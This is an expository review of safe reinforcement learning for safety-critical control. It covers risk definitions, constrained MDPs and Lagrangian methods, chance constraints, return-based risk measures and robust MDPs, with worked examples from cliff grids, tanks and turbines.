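# Training reinforcement learners to avoid dangerous states in safety-critical systems

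## Dangerous states and how a reinforcement learner meets them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program, called an agent or learner, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number indicating how good the result was. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that earn more reward. The method has produced programs that beat professional Go players, and researchers have applied it to walking robots, drones, and simulated gas turbines and chemical tanks.

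Trial and error is poorly suited to systems in which an error means an explosion, a crash or a blackout. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train controllers for such systems. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build on a common definition, in which the learner should earn a high reward while performing reasonably or respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They add that the reward must match the real purpose of the task and that people must be able to intervene. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms optimise performance on the task and do not guarantee safety during training or after deployment.

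### The decision problem

Most work in the field models the controlled system as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, studied the control of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The state consists of the tank's liquid level and the concentrations of two substances. The action sets the outflow, and the reward falls with the square of the gap between that outflow and the rate the column needs. Inflows vary randomly, so the same action in the same state can lead to different levels.

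A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which a controller picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the controller starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. A controller that knows the best policy's Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

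A learner usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates Q-values from experience. Two classic algorithms do this in slightly different ways. Suppose the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. Q-learning then makes this correction, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

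SARSA, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, waits until the learner has chosen its next action $a'$ and uses that action's value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Both algorithms need exploration, since a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest never learns whether another is better. The simplest scheme is the $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. In small problems a table can hold all the Q-values, but larger ones need an approximation, today usually a neural network. Geibel and Wysotzki note that Q-learning loses its general guarantee of convergence when it uses an approximation.

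### A walk along a cliff

The difference between the two updates determines how close a learner goes to danger, as a standard teaching example shows. A walker crosses a grid from one corner to another, and a cliff runs along the edge between them. The walker loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start. The shortest route runs right beside the cliff.

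If the cliff is ten squares long and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the walker moves at random one time in ten on each edge square. A quarter of those moves go over the side, so the chance of falling is 1 in 40 per square, or about 22% per crossing.

Q-learning still learns the edge route. A fall lowers the Q-value of "step towards the cliff", but the maximum in the update discards that value, because the best action on an edge square is always to walk on. The estimates therefore assume that the agent never steps off the cliff while exploring. In SARSA's update, $a'$ is the fatal step one time in 40, so the penalty of 100 makes each edge square about 2.5 points worse on average. Walking one row further in adds only two moves to the whole crossing, so SARSA learns the detour. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows this in a simulation with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where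 the Q-learning agent moved directly above the cliff and the SARSA agent stayed further away.

SARSA is not inherently the safer algorithm. Developers often train with random exploration and then switch it off, and a walker that never moves at random can follow the edge without falling. SARSA also converges to the optimal values if $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero on a suitable schedule during training, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, and it then loses its safety margin. Wind during training affects both algorithms' estimates because it changes the next state $s'$, but if the wind first blows after training, the estimates don't account for it, and a single gust is enough to make a walker on the edge route fall.

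### Failure, risky and doomed states

A failure state is one that the system must not enter. Geibel and Wysotzki call it an error state, and other authors call it an unsafe state. A risky state is one from which a wrong action, a fault or bad luck can soon lead to failure, though it is not itself a failure state. The squares along the cliff are risky. A doomed state is one from which no policy can avoid failure.

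Geibel and Wysotzki mention a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold. Suppose its reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, and the controller sets the flow of coolant. The explosion is the failure. The plant is in a risky state when the reactor is hot but the controller can still bring the temperature down by fully opening the coolant valve in time. Beyond a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it. The plant is then doomed, although the pressure may still be within the permitted range.

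The failure on a power grid is a blackout. Suppose a city draws its electricity over two parallel lines, each loaded to 60% of its capacity. Every customer has power, but the state is risky because if one line drops out, the other has to carry 120% of its capacity, and its protection equipment will soon disconnect it. Whether a state is doomed depends on the available actions as well as on the physics. If the controller can cut off some customers within seconds of losing the first line, it can still keep the rest of the city powered. If its only option is a power station that takes half an hour to start, the state is doomed.

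Doomed states are hard to recognise because the reward may not fall when the learner enters one. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a small gas-turbine simulation to show this. More fuel means more power and more reward, but above half fuel a damaging hum in the combustion chamber grows at every step. The controller can change the fuel setting by only 0.05 per step, and a reward below −1 counts as a failure. Calculating from their equations, with the fuel raised steadily from zero, gives a reward of 2.86 at a setting of 0.85. One more increase raises the reward to 3.14, the highest so far, but makes failure unavoidable. Even if the controller then cuts fuel at every step, the hum keeps growing and the reward falls to about −2 on the fourth step. If it had started cutting at 0.85, it would have avoided the failure.

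The vocabulary varies between papers. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call doomed states "irrecoverable" and give the example of a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but can no longer brake in time. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses the same word. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses "safety-critical" for states in which at least one action may lead directly to an unsafe state, which are close to risky states. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) uses "risky" differently, to cover failure states and states from which no known policy escapes.

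### Risk as a probability

Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ as the probability that a run which starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ ever enters the set $\Phi$ of failure states:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{some } s_t \in \Phi \mid s_0 = s)$$

Risk depends on both the state and the policy. At the start of the edge route, the walker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has a risk of roughly 22% per crossing, and the same walker without random moves has a risk of zero. A state is doomed if every policy has a risk of 1 there. Hans and colleagues use a wider class, called supercritical states, in which every policy has a risk above zero. A drone that would survive a gusty flight 9,999 times out of 10,000 under the best policy is in a supercritical state but not a doomed one.

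Geibel and Wysotzki concede that if failure carries a large negative reward, an optimal policy will generally avoid failure states. But they object that this method doesn't show how large the remaining risk is or let anyone set a limit on it in advance. They also find it inappropriate to offset an explosion against the plant's yield when human lives are at stake. Discounting adds to the problem, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a disaster 500 steps away carries less than 1% of its undiscounted weight. Looking for policies with a steady return doesn't help either. In their grid experiments, a policy that headed for the failure states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal.

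Under this definition, risk equals the expected undiscounted sum of a signal that is 1 when a run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A learner can therefore estimate risk with the same kind of update that it uses for return.

### Where the danger comes from

The cliff walk showed the danger of exploration during training. Hans and colleagues observe that all conventional exploration schemes carry this danger, because each chooses some actions at random and so might choose a fatal one. They state that a system can be explored safely only if a safe policy exists and exploration starts in a safe state.

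Randomness in the environment is a separate source of danger. The inflows to the distillation tank vary whether or not the controller is still learning, so even the best policy may sometimes fail to keep the level within its limits. The practical aim for such systems is to keep the risk below a chosen threshold.

Many developers train a policy in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and then transfer it to the machine. This avoids the danger of exploring on the real machine, but the simulator's model may be wrong. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a model can miss, including a payload's mass distribution, sensor noise, and the unknown plans of other agents. If a gridworld model places a cliff one square too far out, an agent trained in it will step off the real cliff because its Q-values rate that step as safe. One response is to use a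 robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and to plan for the worst case in that set.

Finally, a fault or an attacker can take control away from the policy, for instance when a valve jams or an intruder sends false commands. According to Fraunhofer's *A quick look at safe reinforcement learning*, learned policies are vulnerable, like other machine-learning systems, to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause errors. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima and Kaisers (2019) aim for policies that are robust to "significant rare events" without having encountered any in training. Such events are the reason for a learner to keep its distance from dangerous states even when it knows its environment perfectly and makes no random moves.

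### What a claim of safety can mean

Brunke and colleagues rank safety requirements by strength. At the weakest level a method only encourages safety, either through a penalty or through a limit on the average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

This is the usual form of a constrained MDP, in which the learner maximises return while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit. The limit applies to the average over runs. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees by which a reactor exceeds its permitted temperature, and the limit $d$ is 1. A policy that overshoots by one degree in every run meets the limit, and so does one that stays within the permitted temperature in 99 of every 100 runs and overshoots by 100 degrees in the other.

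A stronger claim specifies the probability of staying safe over a given period. Brunke and colleagues state this probability for each time step, whereas Mestres and colleagues require the system to remain in its safe region over a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If a controller is safe with probability 99.9% at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 1,000 steps without failure only about 37% of the time.

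Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable cost can turn a limit on the average into a limit on the probability, although the two are not equivalent. Suppose the cost counts the steps that a run spends in failure. If the average count is below 0.01, at most one run in a hundred can contain a failure, because each such run counts at least 1. But a low probability of failure does not guarantee a low average, since a single bad run may add 500. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this mismatch by ending the run at the first failure.

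At the strongest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. Engineers often pursue this level with a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety requirement. Proofs at this level always rest on assumptions, such as a maximum wind strength or a maximum error in the model, and Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure of the problem setup. A proof for winds up to 10 metres per second gives no assurance at 12, so a claim of 99.9% safety under realistic conditions may be more useful than a claim of certain safety under conditions that the plant regularly leaves.

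### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Each of these claims can apply to the learning process, the finished policy, or both. Brunke and colleagues want safety during learning to avoid costly hardware failures, and they want the finished policy to be safe because certifying machines that work near people depends on it.

Many methods produce a safe policy but do not keep the learner safe during training. Fraunhofer separates safe optimisation, which builds safety into the criterion that the policy must satisfy, from safe exploration, which keeps the learner away from dangerous actions while it learns. Safe optimisation methods often assume that the learner will enter unsafe states before it finds a safe policy. Learning the risk from experience has the same drawback. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticises Geibel and Wysotzki's approach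 because the learner must visit error states, such as car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies, repeatedly before it can estimate the probability of reaching them. These visits take only computing time in a simulator, but a learner flying a real helicopter needs some knowledge of the danger before its first flight.

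## Proofs about limiting the probability of failure

The simplest way to keep a learner out of failure states is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever it enters one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this works in deterministic systems, where each action has exactly one outcome, if there is an upper limit on how long the system can stay in doomed states before it fails. Some finite penalty is then large enough to make every optimal policy avoid failure, as long as the system starts in a state that is not doomed. With any larger penalty, the optimal policies are still the best of all the safe ones.

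The penalty must be larger when failure can come later, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, by the paper's formula, a penalty of about 23 is always enough if failure happens within 10 steps of becoming unavoidable. If it can take 50 steps, the figure is about 2,150.

When a system has random disturbances, there may be no policy with zero risk. The penalty for failure then determines how much risk the learner will accept in return for more reward. Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a trip, loses 90 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. Driving scores better on average than parking as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. A designer who chose 90 because it looked severe has accepted a crash rate of up to 10%, perhaps without knowing it.

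*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this calculation to nine published reward functions. Seven of them gave a drive that crashes halfway a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would score a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 above staying parked, by the paper's rough estimate. A heavy penalty early in training can teach the learner never to move, so the paper proposes starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

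### Risk as a second signal

To avoid hiding the risk in a penalty, Geibel and Wysotzki give the learner a separate cost signal $\bar r$, the 0-or-1 failure signal whose expected sum is the risk $\rho^\pi(s)$. The user chooses the highest acceptable risk, $\omega$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \sum_s p(s)\,V^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^\pi(s) \le \omega \ \text{ for every starting state } s,$$

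where $p(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$.

To search for a solution, they combine value and risk into one criterion with a weight $\xi \ge 0$:

$$V^\pi_\xi(s) = \xi\,V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s)$$

The learner keeps one set of estimates, $Q$, for the return and another, $\bar Q$, for the risk. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest value of $\xi Q(s',a^*) - \bar Q(s',a^*)$ and uses it in both updates:

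$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\,]$$
$$\bar Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\bar r + \bar Q(s',a^*)\,]$$

The updates for $Q$ and $\bar Q$ need to use the same action. If each used its own best action, $Q$ would describe the most rewarding policy and $\bar Q$ the safest one, and there might be no single policy with both that return and that risk.

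Training starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk counts. If the resulting policy's risk already exceeds $\omega$, the learner has found no acceptable solution. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps and retrains each time, starting from the previous estimates. It stops when the risk in some starting state exceeds $\omega$, and keeps the best policy that stayed within the limit.

If the learner discounts risk at the same rate as reward, the weighted criterion is the value function of an ordinary MDP with reward $\xi r - \bar r$. Dividing this reward by $\xi$ does not change which policy is best, so the learner is in effect using the original reward with a penalty of $1/\xi$ for failure. For example, a weight of $\xi = 0.1$ corresponds to a penalty of 10. The method improves on a plain penalty because the learner estimates the risk separately and uses the estimate to set the penalty.

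However, discounting makes the risk look smaller. A machine that fails with probability 0.1% at every step will eventually fail with certainty, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted risk is only about 9%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the discounted risk is the probability of failure in a run of random length, which stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these runs last about 100 steps on average. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest training with the discounted risk but comparing the undiscounted risk with $\omega$.

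### Results on a grid and a tank

The algorithm's first test was on a 6×6 grid with 11 failure states along two edges. One goal was close to the failure states and another was in the far corner. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earned 1 point, the discount factor was 0.9, and the risk limit $\omega$ was 0.13.

The minimum-risk policy had an average value of 0.442 and kept the risk below the limit from all 25 non-failure squares. From some squares it headed for the farther goal. The maximum-value policy scored 0.46, but its risk exceeded the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two, which kept the risk within the limit from every non-failure square. In this example, even the minimum-risk policy gave up only about 4% of the maximum value. With equal discounting, a weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty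 of about 1.56, which few designers would have guessed.

The second test simulated the feed tank over 16 time steps. The level started at 0.4 and had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, and the ideal outflow was 0.8. Li and colleagues had published a mostly analytical solution in 2002 for a simpler version with limits on the level only. Their solution relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, whereas the learner needed only simulated runs. The table gives the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

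| Method | Level within limits in 80% of runs | Level within limits in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learner that observes the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learner that observes the level did best, but it had information that a fixed schedule cannot use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learner's was better at 80% and worse at 90%.

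In the full version, which also limits the concentrations of both substances, the lowest risk the learner reached was 6.2%, too high for a plant that requires at most 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that extra measurements, such as the inflow rates, would lower this figure. The risks used to make the table are estimates from 1,000 test runs per policy. If the true risk is 10%, the estimate is typically off by about one percentage point.

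### Constrained MDPs and the price of cost

The tank problem is an example of a constrained MDP. The cost $c$ can be any quantity that the designer wants to limit, such as wear, heat or time spent near an obstacle. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward and $V_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost, the constraint is $V_c(\pi) \le d$. A problem may have several such constraints.

The standard approach moves the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

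$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. At a fixed price, the best policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\xi$ in the method above. Primal-dual algorithms alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[\text{measured cost} - d]\big)$$

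Here $\eta$ is a step size. If the limit is 25, the penalty weight rises when the current policy has a cost of 40 and falls when it has a cost of 10. Many deep-learning methods for constrained training use this rule or a variant.

For any non-negative Lagrange multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return achievable within the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds may still exceed the true optimum, by an amount called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero under three conditions. The rewards and constrained quantities must be bounded, some policy must satisfy every limit with a margin (Slater's condition), and the learner must be allowed to use randomised policies.

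The proof describes a policy by the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies. Suppose policy A has a return of 100 and a cost of 50, and policy B has a return of 40 and a cost of 0. A controller that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between them has an average return of 70 and an average cost of 25. A single policy that randomises its actions can produce the same averages. Changing the coin's odds gives every other point on the line between A and B, so the trade-off curve has no dents that could cause a duality gap.

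### Why the best policy may be random

If A and B are the only deterministic policies and the limit is 25, A breaks the limit and B meets it, earning 40. The coin toss also meets the limit and earns 70. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result that with one constraint, one starting state and equal discounting, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

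No penalty $\lambda$ can make a learner choose the right mixture of A and B. Apart from a shared constant, A scores $100 - 50\lambda$ and B scores 40, so the learner prefers A when $\lambda$ is below 1.2 and B when it is above. At exactly 1.2, every mixture has the same score, including pure A, which has twice the permitted risk. Massiani and colleagues make this point with a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk. Their guarantee for large penalties holds only when the permitted risk is zero.

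Randomising can lower the average cost. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to cross a map with a limit on the probability of contact in a picking zone. At intermediate limits, its mixture of routes had an average cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy within the limit. The contact rate met the limit on average, but individual instances could exceed it.

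A limit on average risk may be little comfort to people near the machine. A 2% limit allows a controller to use a policy with a 20% risk on one run in ten and a harmless policy on the others. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent's behaviour predictable, and accepted that this could reduce the return.

Primal-dual training also has trouble when the optimal policy is random. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), the same four researchers who had proved the zero gap, showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it does not guarantee an optimal policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards makes it divide its time this way. If the multipliers keep changing, the agent moves back and forth and its long-run averages satisfy the constraints,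 but the policy in use when training stops may be bad.

To fix this, they include the current multipliers in the state given to the policy and keep updating them during operation. They proved that the long-run averages then satisfy the limits with probability 1. This guarantee is useful for costs that a plant can make up for later, such as hours of excess heat, but not for an explosion.

### From average cost to the probability of failure

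As with the reactor in the previous section, a limit on average cost permits rare but severe overshoots. Suppose a furnace's cost measures overheating, and its average must not exceed 25 per run. A policy with a cost of 25 in every run meets this limit, but so does one with a cost of 250 in one run in ten and zero in the rest. If the furnace lining cracks at a cost of 200, only the second policy ever cracks it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes limits on expected cost as being about "averaged" safety.

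A chance constraint limits a probability instead. It can apply to the total cost of a run:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $d = 25$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this rules out the uneven furnace policy, which exceeds 25 in 10% of its runs. But the controller may now need a memory, because one that has already used 20 of its 25 units should be more careful than one facing the same temperature that has used none. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore allows policies to depend on information about the run so far. Wachi and colleagues show how to track the remaining budget $b_t$, which starts at $d$ and changes by $b_{t+1} = (b_t - c_t)/\gamma$. A run stays within its total budget exactly when no step uses more than what is left.

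Alternatively, the constraint can limit the risk $\rho^\pi(s)$ itself. Whether a run has failed is not a sum over its steps, so standard algorithms cannot handle it directly. Many methods replace it with the expected number of steps spent in failure states, the cautious substitute mentioned earlier. Wachi and colleagues prove the general inequality behind it:

$$\Pr(\text{some } s_t \in \Phi) \ \le\ \sum_t \Pr(s_t \in \Phi) \ =\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps in } \Phi]$$

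The inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. But the substitute can be far too strict. If each failure lasts 50 steps, a limit of 0.01 on the expected count allows a failure in only one run in 5,000, and the learner gives up reward to be safer than required.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that limiting the share of time spent in failure is necessary but not sufficient for keeping a whole run safe. A controller that spends 10 steps of every 1,000-step run in a failure state is safe 99% of the time but fails in every run. The paper's solution is to tighten the limit. With this approach, guaranteeing that 99% of 1,000-step runs stay safe throughout requires a limit of at most 0.001%.

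A chance-constrained problem can be translated exactly into a constrained MDP if failure is permanent in the model, as it is when a run ends at the first failure. For systems that can leave a failure state, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes adding a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether a failure has ever happened. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that the long-run share of time in a permanent failure state equals the probability of ever entering it. The two problems then have the same permitted policies and the same optimal ones, which linear programming can find.

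Mestres and colleagues instead score each run by whether it stayed safe from start to finish, and use many such scores to estimate how changing the policy would affect the probability of a safe run.

### Risk measures based on the return

Another line of work defines risk by how the return, or the total cost $Z$, varies between runs. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, reviews the main criteria:

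- Mean-variance adds a multiple of the variance to the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[Z] + k\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$.
- Exponential utility, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Z}]$ with $\beta > 0$, gives large costs extra weight.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the cost that only a share $\alpha$ of runs exceed.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs.

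Applied to the two furnace policies, these criteria give quite different pictures:

| Criterion | Uneven policy (250 in one run in ten) | Steady policy (25 in every run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Mean-variance, $k = 0.01$ | 81 | 25 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.01$ | 75 | 25 |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0 | 25 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 125 | 25 |

The policy that wrecks the furnace scores better under VaR, because fewer than 20% of its runs have any cost and VaR doesn't account for how high those costs are. Mean-variance has a different flaw, which Rigter points out: lowering the cost of every outcome can make the score worse. With $k = 1$, a policy that always costs 10 scores 10, while a policy that costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability scores 30, although it never costs more. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that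 optimising mean-variance or a percentile such as VaR is NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is known.

Geibel and Wysotzki argue that such measures are unsuitable when the danger lies in particular states, and the tank example supports their argument. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a deviation of zero in every run, so its return has no variance and the best possible worst case. But a calculation from the published inflow figures shows that the tank is above its maximum level at the fourth step in about 30% of runs. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch with an adjustable aversion to bad returns. It found this same policy, and changing the aversion made no real difference.

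However, the tank's reward includes no term for overflow, so the test is hard for any measure based on the return. If instead the return is $-100$ when the policy fails and 0 otherwise, and the policy fails with probability $q$, the variance of the return is $10{,}000\,q(1-q)$. This peaks at $q = 0.5$ and is zero at both $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, so only the average return distinguishes a policy that always fails from one that never does.

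CVaR works better than variance here. It equals $100\,q/\alpha$ when $q$ is below $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.05$, limiting CVaR to 20 is the same as limiting the probability of failure to 1%. Once $q$ reaches $\alpha$, CVaR stays at 100 and cannot distinguish a 5% risk from a 50% one. The argument against return-based measures is therefore strong for variance, but CVaR can express a limit on failure if the cost reflects failure and $\alpha$ is larger than the permitted risk.

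When CVaR is applied to a whole run, the best action can depend on what has already happened. Applying it at each step instead gives an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but this version is more pessimistic. Rigter gives an example with two successive random steps and four equally likely outcomes, of which the worst two have costs of 4 and 2. The average of the worst half is 3, but assuming the worse half of the possibilities at each step gives 4. Worst-case criteria are even more pessimistic and ignore probabilities altogether.

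### Finite states and exact values

The strongest results apply to small problems. Linear programming finds an optimal constrained policy when the states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known. Geibel and Wysotzki guarantee that their learner converges for a fixed $\xi$ if there are finitely many states and both signals have the same discount factor. If that factor is 1, the guarantee has further conditions, which are met if every policy eventually ends the run. With different discount factors, the learner may oscillate between policies. Their grid experiment used different discount factors, so the guarantee did not cover it, though the learner settled as its learning rate shrank. Raising $\xi$ step by step is a heuristic, so even a converged policy may not be the best one within the risk limit.

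The tank has continuous states, and the learner approximated its values with neural networks. As with Q-learning, this approximation removes the convergence guarantee, and training can diverge. An error in $\bar Q$ can also make the learner accept a policy that is too risky. A policy with a true risk of 8% will pass a 5% limit if its estimated risk is 4%.

The zero-gap theorem applies more widely because it allows continuous states. Paternain and colleagues extend it to neural-network policies that can imitate any policy to within an error $\varepsilon$ in each state. The resulting error in how often the policy visits states and takes actions is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. But to use the theorem, the learner has to find the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, and training a neural network does not guarantee that it will.

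All these results also assume a single fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the probabilities are known only to within a range and the duality gap is no longer zero. A primal-dual method can therefore miss the best safe policy even if it solves every step exactly.

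## Proofs about robustness to faults, attacks and wrong models

A fault, an attacker or a modelling error can change the transition probabilities that a learner relies on. Robust methods prepare for this by planning for outcomes worse than the average. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, used the most extreme form of this idea, the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcome. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce Heger's example of a policy whose average return is 1 point higher than another's but whose worst-case return is 266 points lower. A minimax learner rejects this policy, although a learner that maximizes average return would prefer it.

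Heger's algorithm, $\hat Q$-learning, keeps the lowest estimate it has computed so far:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big\{\hat Q(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big\}$$

The estimates start high and can only fall, so a single accident permanently lowers an action's value, however often that action later succeeds. If wind can blow on every square of the cliff grid, then in the worst case a series of gusts carries the walker over the edge from any square, and the detour looks no safer than the edge route.

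Gaskett tested $\hat Q$-learning on a windy cliff grid in 2003 and, according to García and Fernández, found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Heger himself proposed a milder version that ignores bad returns with a probability below a threshold $\alpha$. Like value at risk, it doesn't account for how bad the ignored returns are.

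### Planning with uncertain probabilities

A robust MDP is less extreme because it limits how bad the probabilities can be. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition probabilities, and the learner looks for the policy with the best average return under the worst model in the set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

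Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the standard theory in 2005. Their central result is a robust version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a\ \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)}\ \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of possible transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. The set may be a range around each estimated probability, often wider where there is less data. To solve the equation, a program starts with a guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. For each action, it shifts as much probability as the set allows to the worst successor states, then picks the action with the best result.

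Suppose failure carries a penalty of 100, and an action's probability of failure is estimated at 0.02 but could be as high as 0.06. The action's average penalty is then 2 according to the estimate and 6 in the worst case. If an alternative always carries a penalty of 4, the ordinary rule selects the original action and the robust rule selects the alternative. The robust choice increases the average penalty by 2 per run if the estimate is right, and reduces it by 2 if the true probability is 0.06.

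The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case separately for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, lets a program compute values one state at a time, but the resulting worst case can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a drone has to climb over a wall and then land, with a payload of unknown weight. With a heavy payload, the climb fails with probability 6% and the landing with probability 2%. A light payload reverses these figures. The total risk is about 8% whatever the payload weighs. A rectangular model gives about 12%, because it assumes a heavy payload during the climb and a light one during the landing.

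Rigter points out that this robust criterion guards against uncertainty about the probabilities, but considers only the average outcome once they are fixed. He considers it a natural choice when a policy runs many times and the good and bad runs average out. In the example above, the worst-case cost of 6 is itself an average over runs that cost either 0 or 100. Rigter also warns that the method can worsen performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely worst case.

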